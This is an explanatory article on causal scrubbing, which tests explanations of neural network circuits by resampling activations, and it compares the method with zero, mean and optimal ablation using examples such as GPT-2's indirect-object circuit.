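# Causal scrubbing: testing explanations of neural networks by resampling activations

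## What causal scrubbing tests and what it needs

Causal scrubbing is a procedure for testing an explanation of how a neural network produces a behaviour. The tester states the explanation precisely and works out which of the network's internal values should be interchangeable if it is right. The tester then replaces those values with ones the same network computed on other inputs, and measures how much of the original performance remains. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, a set of posts published in December 2022. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes as the search for understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify what happens inside an opaque model. Faithfulness is hard to establish because an explanation can match a network's outputs even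 when the network produces them in a different way.

### Networks as graphs

A neural network takes an input, such as a piece of text, and puts it through a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, using numbers called weights that were set during training. A computational graph is a diagram of this calculation in which nodes are operations and edges show which outputs feed which operations. A node's activation is the value it takes on a particular input, so activations change from input to input even though the trained network's weights are fixed. The graph can be drawn at different levels of detail. A node can be one neuron or a whole layer, as long as the whole graph computes the same thing as the network.

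The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. A probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01, 50% gives about 0.69, and 1% gives about 4.6. The behaviour that researchers most often set out to explain is a model's low loss on a particular dataset.

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and adds a second vector for its position. The result is the first state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. At the end, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard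 formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The layers come in two types. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the vector at each position separately through a set of neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and gives better matches larger weights. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, and another matrix maps the result back into the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head moves information from, while the values determine what information it moves. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

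Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final state is a plain sum:

final stream = embeddings + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A transformer's residual stream is a sum of terms, so it is easy to redraw the model as a different graph. A tester who thinks that three heads matter can give each of them a node and group all the other terms into a fourth. But the terms are not independent. A head in layer 2 takes its input from a stream that layers 0 and 1 have already added to, so its node must also include those earlier computations.

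### An example of a mechanistic explanation

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The paper proposes that the model follows a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

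This explanation is mechanistic because Wang and colleagues tied its steps to parts of the network. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared before and pass on the position of the first John. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to steer later heads away from John. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including some supporting heads, the full explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers call a subgraph that is responsible for one behaviour a circuit.

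An explanation like this one makes claims about both location (only these 26 of the 144 heads perform the task) and content (this head carries the position of the repeated name). The methods in use before causal scrubbing were much better at testing claims about location than those about content.

### Ablate, then measure

Ablating a component means removing it, or overwriting its activation with something uninformative, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Redwood Research uses the name "ablate, then measure" for the practice of testing an explanation this way. The researcher ablates the parts that are important according to the explanation and checks that performance drops, or ablates the parts that are unimportant according to it and checks that performance holds. Three projects from 2022 used this method.

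Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation, using sines and cosines at five key frequencies. In a later paper on the same work, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote the output logits as a sum of waves and set chosen waves to zero. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

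A related check looked at the MLP layer, where ten directions carry the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than a uniform guess among 113 answers (about 4.73). This is very clean ablation evidence, but the improvement in the first test makes it a slightly awkward confirmation, because the improved network is no longer quite the network being explained.

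The evidence was messier in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. The researchers proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, meaning the way predictions improve as a text goes on. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They then deleted attention heads at test time and recomputed this score, performing more than 50,000 such ablations over the course of their models' training. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

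Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the limits of deleting heads. If two heads do similar work, deleting one can hide its importance. In a model with MLP layers, deleting a head can disrupt later neurons by shifting their usual input, even if the head has no meaningful role. Deleting most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because the damage to ordinary prediction left more tokens for in-context learning to get right. For their largest models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations.

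Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results. They also considered zero arbitrary, since later nodes may depend on a component's average output. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but used three unrelated names, so the averages held no information about which name was repeated. With every head outside the circuit set to its average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference (the gap between the scores of the two names).

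That is weaker support than it sounds, because a smaller circuit, built as a naive baseline without several groups of heads, did about as well. Redundancy was part of the problem. When they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. So they added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit did well when they removed heads at random or by whole class, but failed when a greedy search picked the heads. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

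### Why Redwood Research called this ad hoc

These checks were all reasonable, but the researchers had tailored each one to its own case. The induction-heads study offered six lines of evidence, including ablation, but no rule for combining them. Redwood Research objected that to judge such a result, readers have to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then use their own judgement. That does not scale to larger models, subtler behaviours or bigger research teams. Redwood's researchers drew a comparison with property-based testing in software, where a programmer states what should hold and a machine generates the tests.

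The other complaint is that ablation suits claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each component processes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues make this point in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a separate write-up of the same work. If deleting a duplicate token head lowers performance, the head was doing something useful. But the drop would look the same whether the head was passing on the position of the repeated name or the name itself.

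To separate those two possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran a different type of experiment, in which they patched in the outputs of the duplicate token heads and induction heads from other sentences. When the other sentence had a different repeated name in the same position, almost nothing changed. When the position information differed, the logit difference fell nearly as far as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads, which come next in the circuit. The duplicate token and induction heads were evidently passing on position. However, the experiment required a purpose-built dataset and tested only one link in one circuit.

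Ad hoc evaluation is still common despite the criticism. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, describes most studies as relying on it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical example, measuring how models perform a task after all their induction heads are set to zero. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above it. As a control, zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. These results are decent evidence for a claim about location.

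### The core idea

Causal scrubbing generalises the patching experiment on the repeated name. An explanation implies that certain activations can be swapped without hurting performance. If a component carries only the position of the repeated name, its activation on one sentence should be replaceable with its activation on any other sentence that has the repeated name in that position. If a component plays no part in the behaviour, its activation should be replaceable with one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps together, working back from the output to the input and choosing each replacement at random from those the explanation permits, and then measures performance. A large drop means the network was using information that the explanation omits or misdescribes. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways. The replacements are activations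 from real inputs rather than zeros or averages, because a real activation keeps its normal range of values and loses only its connection to the current input.

### Authors and posts

Eight people at Redwood Research devised causal scrubbing: Lawrence Chan, Buck Shlegeris, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Ryan Greenblatt, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Nate Thomas, Jenny Nitishinskaya and Ansh Radhakrishnan. They credit the indirect-object project, another Redwood Research project, which Shlegeris co-authored, as a strong inspiration. They described the method in four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The main post, *Causal Scrubbing: a method for rigorously testing interpretability hypotheses*, sets out the algorithm and summarises the results. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* gives the formal arguments and the reasons for design choices. The other two posts report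 results on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and on induction heads in a two-layer language model. Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability work a few months later, so these posts are still the fullest account of the method by the people who devised it.

### What a tester needs

A tester needs a dataset, a performance measure, a hypothesis and access to the network's activations.

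The dataset pairs each input with its correct label and defines the behaviour under test. Someone who wants to explain induction might include only prompts in which the pair AB has already occurred and which end in A, with B as the label. A good score then supports the explanation only on prompts of that type. The dataset must also contain enough examples to swap between. If the explanation permits a swap only between texts with the same first name at token positions 12, 45 and 317, ordinary web text will probably contain only one example, so there will be nothing to swap it with.

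The performance measure is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each item $x$ in the dataset $D$. The tester tries to explain its average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, and the test compares that average with the one the network produces after the swaps. Usually $f$ is the loss, but it can be any quantity that can be averaged. In the appendix's example, the behaviour to explain is the correlation between the activation of a neuron in an image classifier and whether a curve in the image is close to a certain angle.

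The hypothesis is the explanation stated formally. It consists of a graph of the network and its performance measure, a simpler graph of what the network supposedly computes, and a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to the nodes of the network's graph. Causal scrubbing tests explanations but does not find them, so the tester has to supply the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing requires access to a network's activations. The tester must be able to record the value of any node on any input, insert it into a run on a different input, and let the rest of the network compute from there. This requires the weights and the code that runs them, so if a commercial model returns only text, only its owner can test it this way. Causal scrubbing also requires a fair amount of computation, because a single scrubbed run can combine activations from dozens of different inputs.

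## Writing an explanation as a correspondence between two graphs

Causal scrubbing needs an explanation precise enough for a program to work out which swaps the explanation permits. "This head passes on the position of the repeated name" is too vague, because it doesn't specify where the head gets its information or which other parts of the network use the result. The tester has to turn such sentences into two graphs and a map between them.

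### The behaviour

When the behaviour is low loss, the performance measure $f$ takes an item $x$, made up of an input $z$ and its label $y$, and returns the loss:

$$f(x) = \text{loss}(\text{model}(z),\, y)$$

So $f$ includes the loss calculation as well as the network, and it takes both the input and the label. The label and the loss are ordinary nodes in the graph, and the whole graph outputs a single number.

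Chan and colleagues note that induction heads, besides repeating exact pairs, also seem to raise the probability of tokens that resemble B after tokens that resemble A. They also note that the heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage. A hypothesis about induction has to cover these effects only if the dataset contains texts in which they occur.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

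A hypothesis is a triple $(G, I, c)$:

- The model graph $G$ computes $f$. It must be extensionally equal to $f$, meaning that it gives the same output on every possible input, although it may get there by different steps.
- The interpretation graph $I$ is the simpler calculation that the network supposedly carries out.
- The correspondence $c$ assigns to each node of $I$ the node of $G$ that supposedly represents it.

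The correspondence $c$ must be an injective graph homomorphism from $I$ to $G$. "Injective" means that $c$ maps different nodes of $I$ to different nodes of $G$. "Graph homomorphism" means that if one node feeds another in $I$, the matching nodes in $G$ must have an edge in the same direction. Each graph has a single input node and a single output node, and $c$ matches input with input and output with output. Both graphs take a complete item $x$, including its label, so the tester can evaluate them on the same data.

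Together these conditions place a copy of $I$ inside $G$, made up of complete paths from input to output. The tester declares every node and edge of $G$ outside the copy unimportant for the behaviour. In one early hypothesis about induction heads, Chan and colleagues gave $I$ the same structure as $G$ but left out the edge from the first attention layer to the values of the induction heads. They did not specify what any node computes, so their hypothesis was just that the first layer has no relevant effect on what information the induction heads move.

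### A small example

Redwood Research illustrates the definition with a network that receives three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and has to output true or false. Nodes A, B and C each take all three numbers as input. Node D computes the prediction from the outputs of A, B and C, and the output node computes the log loss of that prediction against the label $y$.

The proposed explanation is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second number is above 3, and D takes the OR of the two results. Under this explanation, C and the third number do not matter.

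Two added assumptions make the example easy to calculate with. Let the three numbers be independent and uniform on the digits 0 to 9, and let the label be true exactly when at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. There are then 1,000 equally likely triples. Six of the ten digits are above 3, so each check succeeds with probability 0.6. Both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves the OR true with probability 0.84. With primes marking the nodes of $I$, the correspondence looks like this (the input and output nodes are omitted):

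| Node of $I$ | What it computes | Node of $G$ | How it sorts the 1,000 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1'$ | the first number | $z_1$ | ten groups of 100 |
| $z_2'$ | the second number | $z_2$ | ten groups of 100 |
| A′ | is the first number above 3? | A | 600 yes, 400 no |
| B′ | is the second number above 3? | B | 600 yes, 400 no |
| D′ | A′ or B′ | D | 840 true, 160 false |
| $y'$ | the label | $y$ | 840 true, 160 false |

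The nodes $z_3$ and C have no counterpart in $I$. The edges from $z_2$ to A and from $z_1$ to B have none either, even though the four nodes they connect all appear in the table. The first number is therefore important as an input to A but not to B, so importance is a property of paths through the graph rather than of individual nodes.

A tester who prefers a complete map can add nodes to $I$ for the unimportant parts and give each a constant value across inputs. All inputs are then equivalent at such a node, which expresses the claim that the corresponding activation carries nothing relevant.

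The calculation in $I$ does not have to solve the task correctly, because the hypothesis is meant to explain the network's actual average loss, mistakes included. Suppose the label were true when the first two numbers add up to more than 7. The OR would then wrongly output true on (4, 0, 9), because 4 is above 3 but the sum is only 4. A hypothesis with the same $I$ would imply that the network gets this input wrong too.

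### What the correspondence asserts and what the test checks

The correspondence pairs nodes but doesn't specify how their values relate. Matching A′ with A means that, under the explanation, A's activation represents whether the first number is above 3, in any encoding. A might output 1 for yes and 0 for no, or 40 and −2.7, or a vector of several hundred numbers that differs slightly for every input.

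Causal scrubbing uses A′ only to sort the inputs into equivalence classes. Two inputs are equivalent at A′, and so belong to the same class, if A′ has the same value on both. The triples (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent at A′ because both begin with a number above 3. They are also equivalent at D′, which is true for both, but not at B′, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do equally well when A's activation on one of these triples replaces its activation on the other.

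Redwood Research says this is weaker than the intuitive claim about representation and too weak to rule out every incorrect hypothesis. As a result, the names of the values make no difference. If A′ computed whether the first number is 3 or less, and the tester adjusted D′ to match, the classes and the score would stay the same.

A more troublesome consequence is that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated across the dataset, because they divide the inputs into the same groups. A tester who mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other will see no penalty. If the features are only strongly correlated, the penalty may be small.

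A more detailed graph can let the test catch mistakes that it would otherwise miss. Suppose the third number in the example always equalled the first, and a tester wrongly wrote that A checks the third. If $I$ has a single edge from the whole input to A′, the test can't detect the mistake. If the graphs have separate nodes for the three numbers, the mistake implies that A doesn't depend on $z_1$, so the test will feed A a random first number and performance will drop.

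The matching also has to be exact. If a feature is 0.501 on one input and 0.502 on another, the inputs fall into different classes, so causal scrubbing will not swap them. When a feature varies continuously, almost every input may be the only member of its class, which leaves little to test. Redwood Research calls this an inconsistency in its approach, because in practice it accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. The usual workaround is to redraw the model graph.

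### Redrawing the model graph

$G$ only has to equal $f$ on every input, so the tester may replace it with any other graph that does the same. Most of the work of formalising an explanation is finding a version of $G$ in which each important quantity has its own node.

Some rewrites follow from the rules for $c$. If a component does different jobs on two paths, two nodes of $I$ would have to map to the same node of $G$, which is not allowed because $c$ is injective. The tester therefore duplicates the component in $G$ and maps one node of $I$ to each copy. The reverse problem arises when several components compute the same feature, because $c$ maps each node of $I$ to only one node of $G$. The tester can either duplicate the node in $I$, so that the test draws a separate replacement for each component, or merge the components into one node of $G$, so that their replacements all come from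 the same input. The choice matters because separate replacements are safe only if the network does not depend on the components matching in details that the feature leaves out.

Other rewrites split an activation into a sum. Many claims in interpretability are about a subspace, meaning a direction or set of directions within an activation vector. To test such a claim, the tester writes the activation as its projection onto the subspace plus a remainder. For example, if the activation is (3, 5) and the claim is about the first axis, the sum is (3, 0) + (0, 5). Each term gets its own node, and only the projection gets a counterpart in $I$. The network still computes the same function, but the tester can now replace the remainder without changing the projection.

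The same trick works for a prediction of the activation itself. Suppose the tester has a formula that takes the input and gives a value $b$ for what an activation $a$ should be. The tester rewrites the activation as

$$a = b + (a - b)$$

and declares the error term $a - b$ unimportant. If the formula gives 0.50 and the actual activation is 0.53, the error is 0.03. The test might replace that error with −0.02 from another input, in which case the network continues with 0.48. With a good formula, the errors are small or irrelevant and performance holds. With a poor one, the errors contain information that the network needs, and swapping them does damage.

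This rewrite allows tests of claims about continuous quantities, since the tester no longer needs two inputs with exactly the same value. Redwood Research used it to test a claim that one head in its parentheses checker measures the proportion of parentheses that are open.

The split does not have to be a sum. In the comments on the main post, one of Redwood's researchers pointed out that if an MLP layer's output equals a product of two functions, the tester can give each factor its own node. Redwood had not needed such a split in its own work.

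Chan and colleagues write that allowing rewrites is one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach, even though it looks innocuous. Two people can rewrite the same network as incompatible graphs, which leaves no common graph on which to combine their claims or check one against the other.

### Features that share a neuron

Testers can also use rewriting to handle superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features, seems to be a bad fit for a method that matches one node with one meaning.

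Chan and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one neuron. The features $u$ and $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to predict $\alpha u^2 + \beta v^2$ for fixed numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = (pu + qv)^2 + e$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the weights that training adjusts. If both features are usually zero and about equally useful, the best solution can be to make both weights non-zero, so that the neuron carries $u$ and $v$ at once. Multiplying out the square gives an equivalent graph with separate terms:

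$$\hat{y} = p^2u^2 + q^2v^2 + 2pq\,uv + e$$

The first two terms each depend on one feature. The third is interference, an error that appears only when both features are active. In the hypothesis, the $u^2$ and $v^2$ terms have counterparts in $I$ but the interference does not, so the test takes the interference from another input chosen at random.

This changes individual predictions. An input with only one active feature, which had no interference before, may now receive some. But the average squared error stays the same. Because $u$ and $v$ are independent with mean zero, the interference is uncorrelated with the rest of the prediction error, and it adds $4p^2q^2$ to the average loss whether it comes from the same input or another.

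The hypothesis that the interference is noise can be tested. If another part of the network were compensating for the interference, the compensation would not match random interference, and the loss would rise. An unchanged loss is therefore evidence that the network leaves the error uncorrected.

In principle, the strategy works for larger networks, with a copy of the relevant neurons for each feature and one error term for the rest. The explanation is then as large as the network would be if every feature had its own neurons. The tester must also already know what the features are, and identifying them in real language models is a hard problem.

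### Specificity and the lookup table

A hypothesis can meet all the conditions without explaining anything. For example, the model graph $G$ can have a single step between input and output, a lookup table that lists the value of $f$ for every input (1,000 rows in the example with three digits). This $G$ is allowed because it equals $f$ everywhere. The tester can use the same table as $I$ and match input with input and output with output. There are no activations in between to replace, so the average cannot change and the hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though it only restates what the network outputs for each input.

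The model graph can be even less informative when $f$ counts mistakes and the network makes none. Since $f$ is zero on every input, a single node that always outputs zero is a valid model graph.

The lookup table is the least specific hypothesis, meaning that it claims the least about the mechanism. A hypothesis becomes more specific when the tester divides a calculation into more steps, removes edges, or sorts inputs into larger classes, and each change allows more replacements.

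In the running example, a tester could propose an interpretation whose only intermediate node, apart from the label, is D′. When the correct answer is true, the tester could then replace D's activation with its value on any of the 840 triples for which the OR is true, but D would always get A, B and C from the same triple. Under the full hypothesis, the tester could also take A from one triple, B from another and C from a third, and run D on a combination that may never have occurred together.

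Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they do not define a measure of specificity. Causal scrubbing is a way to work out what a hypothesis predicts, and readers have to judge for themselves whether the hypothesis was worth testing. They therefore need to see the graphs behind a score to interpret it.

### Quicksort and mergesort

Specificity also determines whether the test can distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same result. For example, quicksort and mergesort are extensionally equal because both put a list in order, but they work differently. Quicksort picks an element, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and sorts each group. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them.

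If an interpretation graph has one node labelled "sort the list", the test verifies that node only up to extensional equality, so a network will pass whether it runs quicksort or mergesort. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, has argued that causal scrubbing can distinguish such mechanisms when the graph is more detailed. If the tester breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network uses mergesort, the intermediate values will not correspond and the hypothesis will fail to explain the network's performance.

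In the three-number example, such a failure occurs with a second network in which A checks whether *either* of the first two numbers is above 3, and D copies A. This network gives the same answers as the original, so a hypothesis with only D′ passes. But the full hypothesis says that the second number does not matter to A, so the test may give A a random one. When the first two numbers are both 3 or less, the random second number will be above 3 six times in ten, and each time the network will wrongly answer true.

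## Choosing what replaces an activation

When a component is unimportant under a hypothesis, the tester must choose a replacement for its activation. Besides zero and mean ablation, the main options are variants of resampling ablation, which uses the component's activation on another input from the dataset. Causal scrubbing is based on resampling ablation.

The choice of replacement can greatly change the measured damage. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network adds this number to its answer. Let the damage be the squared difference between the new answer and the original one. Zero ablation changes the answer by 4 or 6, so the average damage is 26. Mean ablation inserts 5, which always changes the answer by 1, so the average damage is 1. Resampling inserts the original value half the time and changes the answer by 2 the other half, so the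 average damage is 2. Of the 26 under zero ablation, 25 comes from removing the component's average output of 5, and only 1 comes from losing information about the input.

### What "this doesn't matter" means

Redwood Research argues that the replacement should follow from the claim being tested. When researchers say that a network does not use an activation, they usually mean that the activation carries no information about the current input that is relevant to the behaviour. They can't mean it literally, because then any value could replace the activation, even an enormous number or NaN (the code for an undefined result), and such values would break almost any real network. The network may still need the activation to have its usual average and spread. Resampling preserves both, so it tests the usual claim directly.

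Zero ablation tests whether the network can do without the component's entire output, and mean ablation tests whether a constant can replace that output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates the difference with the indirect-object task. Zero ablation removes even the information that is the same in every sentence, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

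Resampling also preserves any information that the original and replacement inputs share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them finds the components that handle the leader's identity, but misses any that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries. A finding that a component is unimportant therefore applies only to the dataset used.

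### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

The first objection to replacing an activation with zero or an average is that the network may never produce that value. For example, the modular-addition network from the grokking study represents numbers as points around circles, and evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre, where none of them lies. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such a value, so a drop in performance may only show that the value was unusual.

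Second, the effect on the score can be unpredictable. Suppose a network predicts a quantity, and setting an irrelevant module to its mean raises every prediction by 1. The module looks useful if the predictions were 2 too high, because the error grows to 3, but harmful if they were 2 too low, because the error shrinks to 1. Random activations from real inputs avoid this constant shift.

Finally, replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and is trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is 0, zero and mean ablation both look like dropout, so M3 takes over, performance holds,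 and the tester wrongly concludes that the network wasn't using M2. Resampling replaces M2's activation with one from a different input. That activation looks normal, so the network doesn't switch to M3, and performance falls.

Redwood's researchers concede that this example is somewhat unrealistic, though the backup heads in GPT-2 small behave in a similar way. Resampling doesn't reliably expose that kind of redundancy either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well the effect of ablating each head alone identifies the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.753 with mean ablation and 0.691 with resampling. Removing the primary heads before measuring each head's effect made much more difference than changing the replacement, and raised the score to between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the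 replacement.

### The case against resampling

A resampled activation can carry wrong information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does damage: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts information about a different one. Spoofing may cause the model to process the input as if it were the other one, or may give it a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of a component's importance should count only the damage from deletion.

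Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant is $a$. Any replacement $A$ chosen independently of the input, including a resampled one, has an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \geq \min_a g(a)$$

because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The best constant provides no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss to spoofing. In the example with 4 and 6, the best constant is 5. Half of resampling's damage of 2 is therefore deletion, and the other half is spoofing.

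In GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for a much larger share of the damage. Li and Janson measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions on the indirect-object task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Among the 1,000-edge circuits they found, the best under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling.

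These numbers are a good reason not to treat the size of a resampling drop as a measure of a component's importance, but they are a weaker objection to using resampling to test a hypothesis. If an activation carries nothing relevant, its replacement from another input carries nothing relevant either, so it can't spoof. A drop is still evidence that the hypothesis left something out, though the omission may be as minor as the fact that two components' noise usually cancels.

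Optimal ablation also measures something different, namely how well the model could perform without the component. In the dropout example, it would replace M2's activation with a constant close to 0, M3 would take over, and M2 would again look unimportant. That is the right result for testing whether the network can work without M2, but the wrong one for testing whether it uses M2.

Resampling can still produce activations outside the network's natural distribution. Each replacement is a value the network really computed, but the combination may be new. Suppose an activation is always near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Resampling only the first coordinate can produce (−1, 1), which never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods push activations away from their natural distribution.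 The risk is greatest when a tester splits an activation into several nodes and replaces only some of them.

### How much the scores change

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested some of the circuits. Replacing activations outside the indirect-object circuit with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not when they ablated only the connections between heads. Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object task, and one of its researchers called the results mediocre.

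In the same retest, the circuit's score rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete without the number of sentences averaged. They suspect that an average over a few sentences still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many removes the names. An average over a single sentence is a resampled activation, so a mean over a small sample lies between resampling and averaging over many sentences.

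The largest difference came from a circuit that the open language model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports a famous athlete plays. In a forum post also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the researchers report that switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the circuit's accuracy to zero. Without information about the athlete, a model can still guess the right sport a third of the time. Resampling gives it information about an athlete in another sport, which can push its accuracy below a third. The original study had only tried to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the drop to zero doesn't refute it.

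Even when a network's algorithm is known, the correct circuit depends on how activations are replaced. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program for computing the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves the edge's value unchanged and makes it look unimportant, while zero ablation erases the positions and makes the edge look essential. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on this network because they used or approximated resampling, while the answer key was based on zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when they worked on edges and were compared with an answer key based on resampling.

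Whether zero or mean ablation is harsher varies between studies. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because the extracted model needed more components to keep its performance. However, *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. One possible reason is that an optimiser selected which activations to remove in those transformers, and it may favour removals that happen to help.

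A paper from October 2026 puts the three methods on a common scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron's activation is $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

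$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 removes its signal about the verdict, and a dose of −1 changes it to 4, the partner's value.

- Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −5, which pushes five times as hard towards "false" as the partner's own value would.
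- Mean ablation with a mean of 5 gives a dose of 0 for this pair. For a pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.4, the same mean gives −5, because the small difference between the two makes any offset count for more. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found under mean ablation was 5.1 in size.
- Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or near −1, with equal chance. The average is close to 0, but no single run has the signal removed. In the real models, the variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48.

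The dose matters because other parts of the network respond to it. Of 81 downstream directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, so how much the network appears to compensate depends on the ablation. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and the indirect-object circuit, and the proportional rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1. In causal scrubbing, one resampled run is therefore weak evidence about an activation declared unimportant, and the tester needs to average over many runs. If the hypothesis is instead that the neuron represents the verdict, causal scrubbing swaps activations only between statements with the same verdict, and the dose stays near 1.

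Some recent studies deal with the problem by using more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of heads both by removing them and by patching them in two directions.

### One replacement input or several

Under most hypotheses, many activations are unimportant, so the tester also has to decide whether to take their replacements from the same input. The three-number example has five unimportant inputs: the second and third numbers at node A, the first and third at B, and C at D. The tester could take all five replacements from one random triple or draw a new triple for each.

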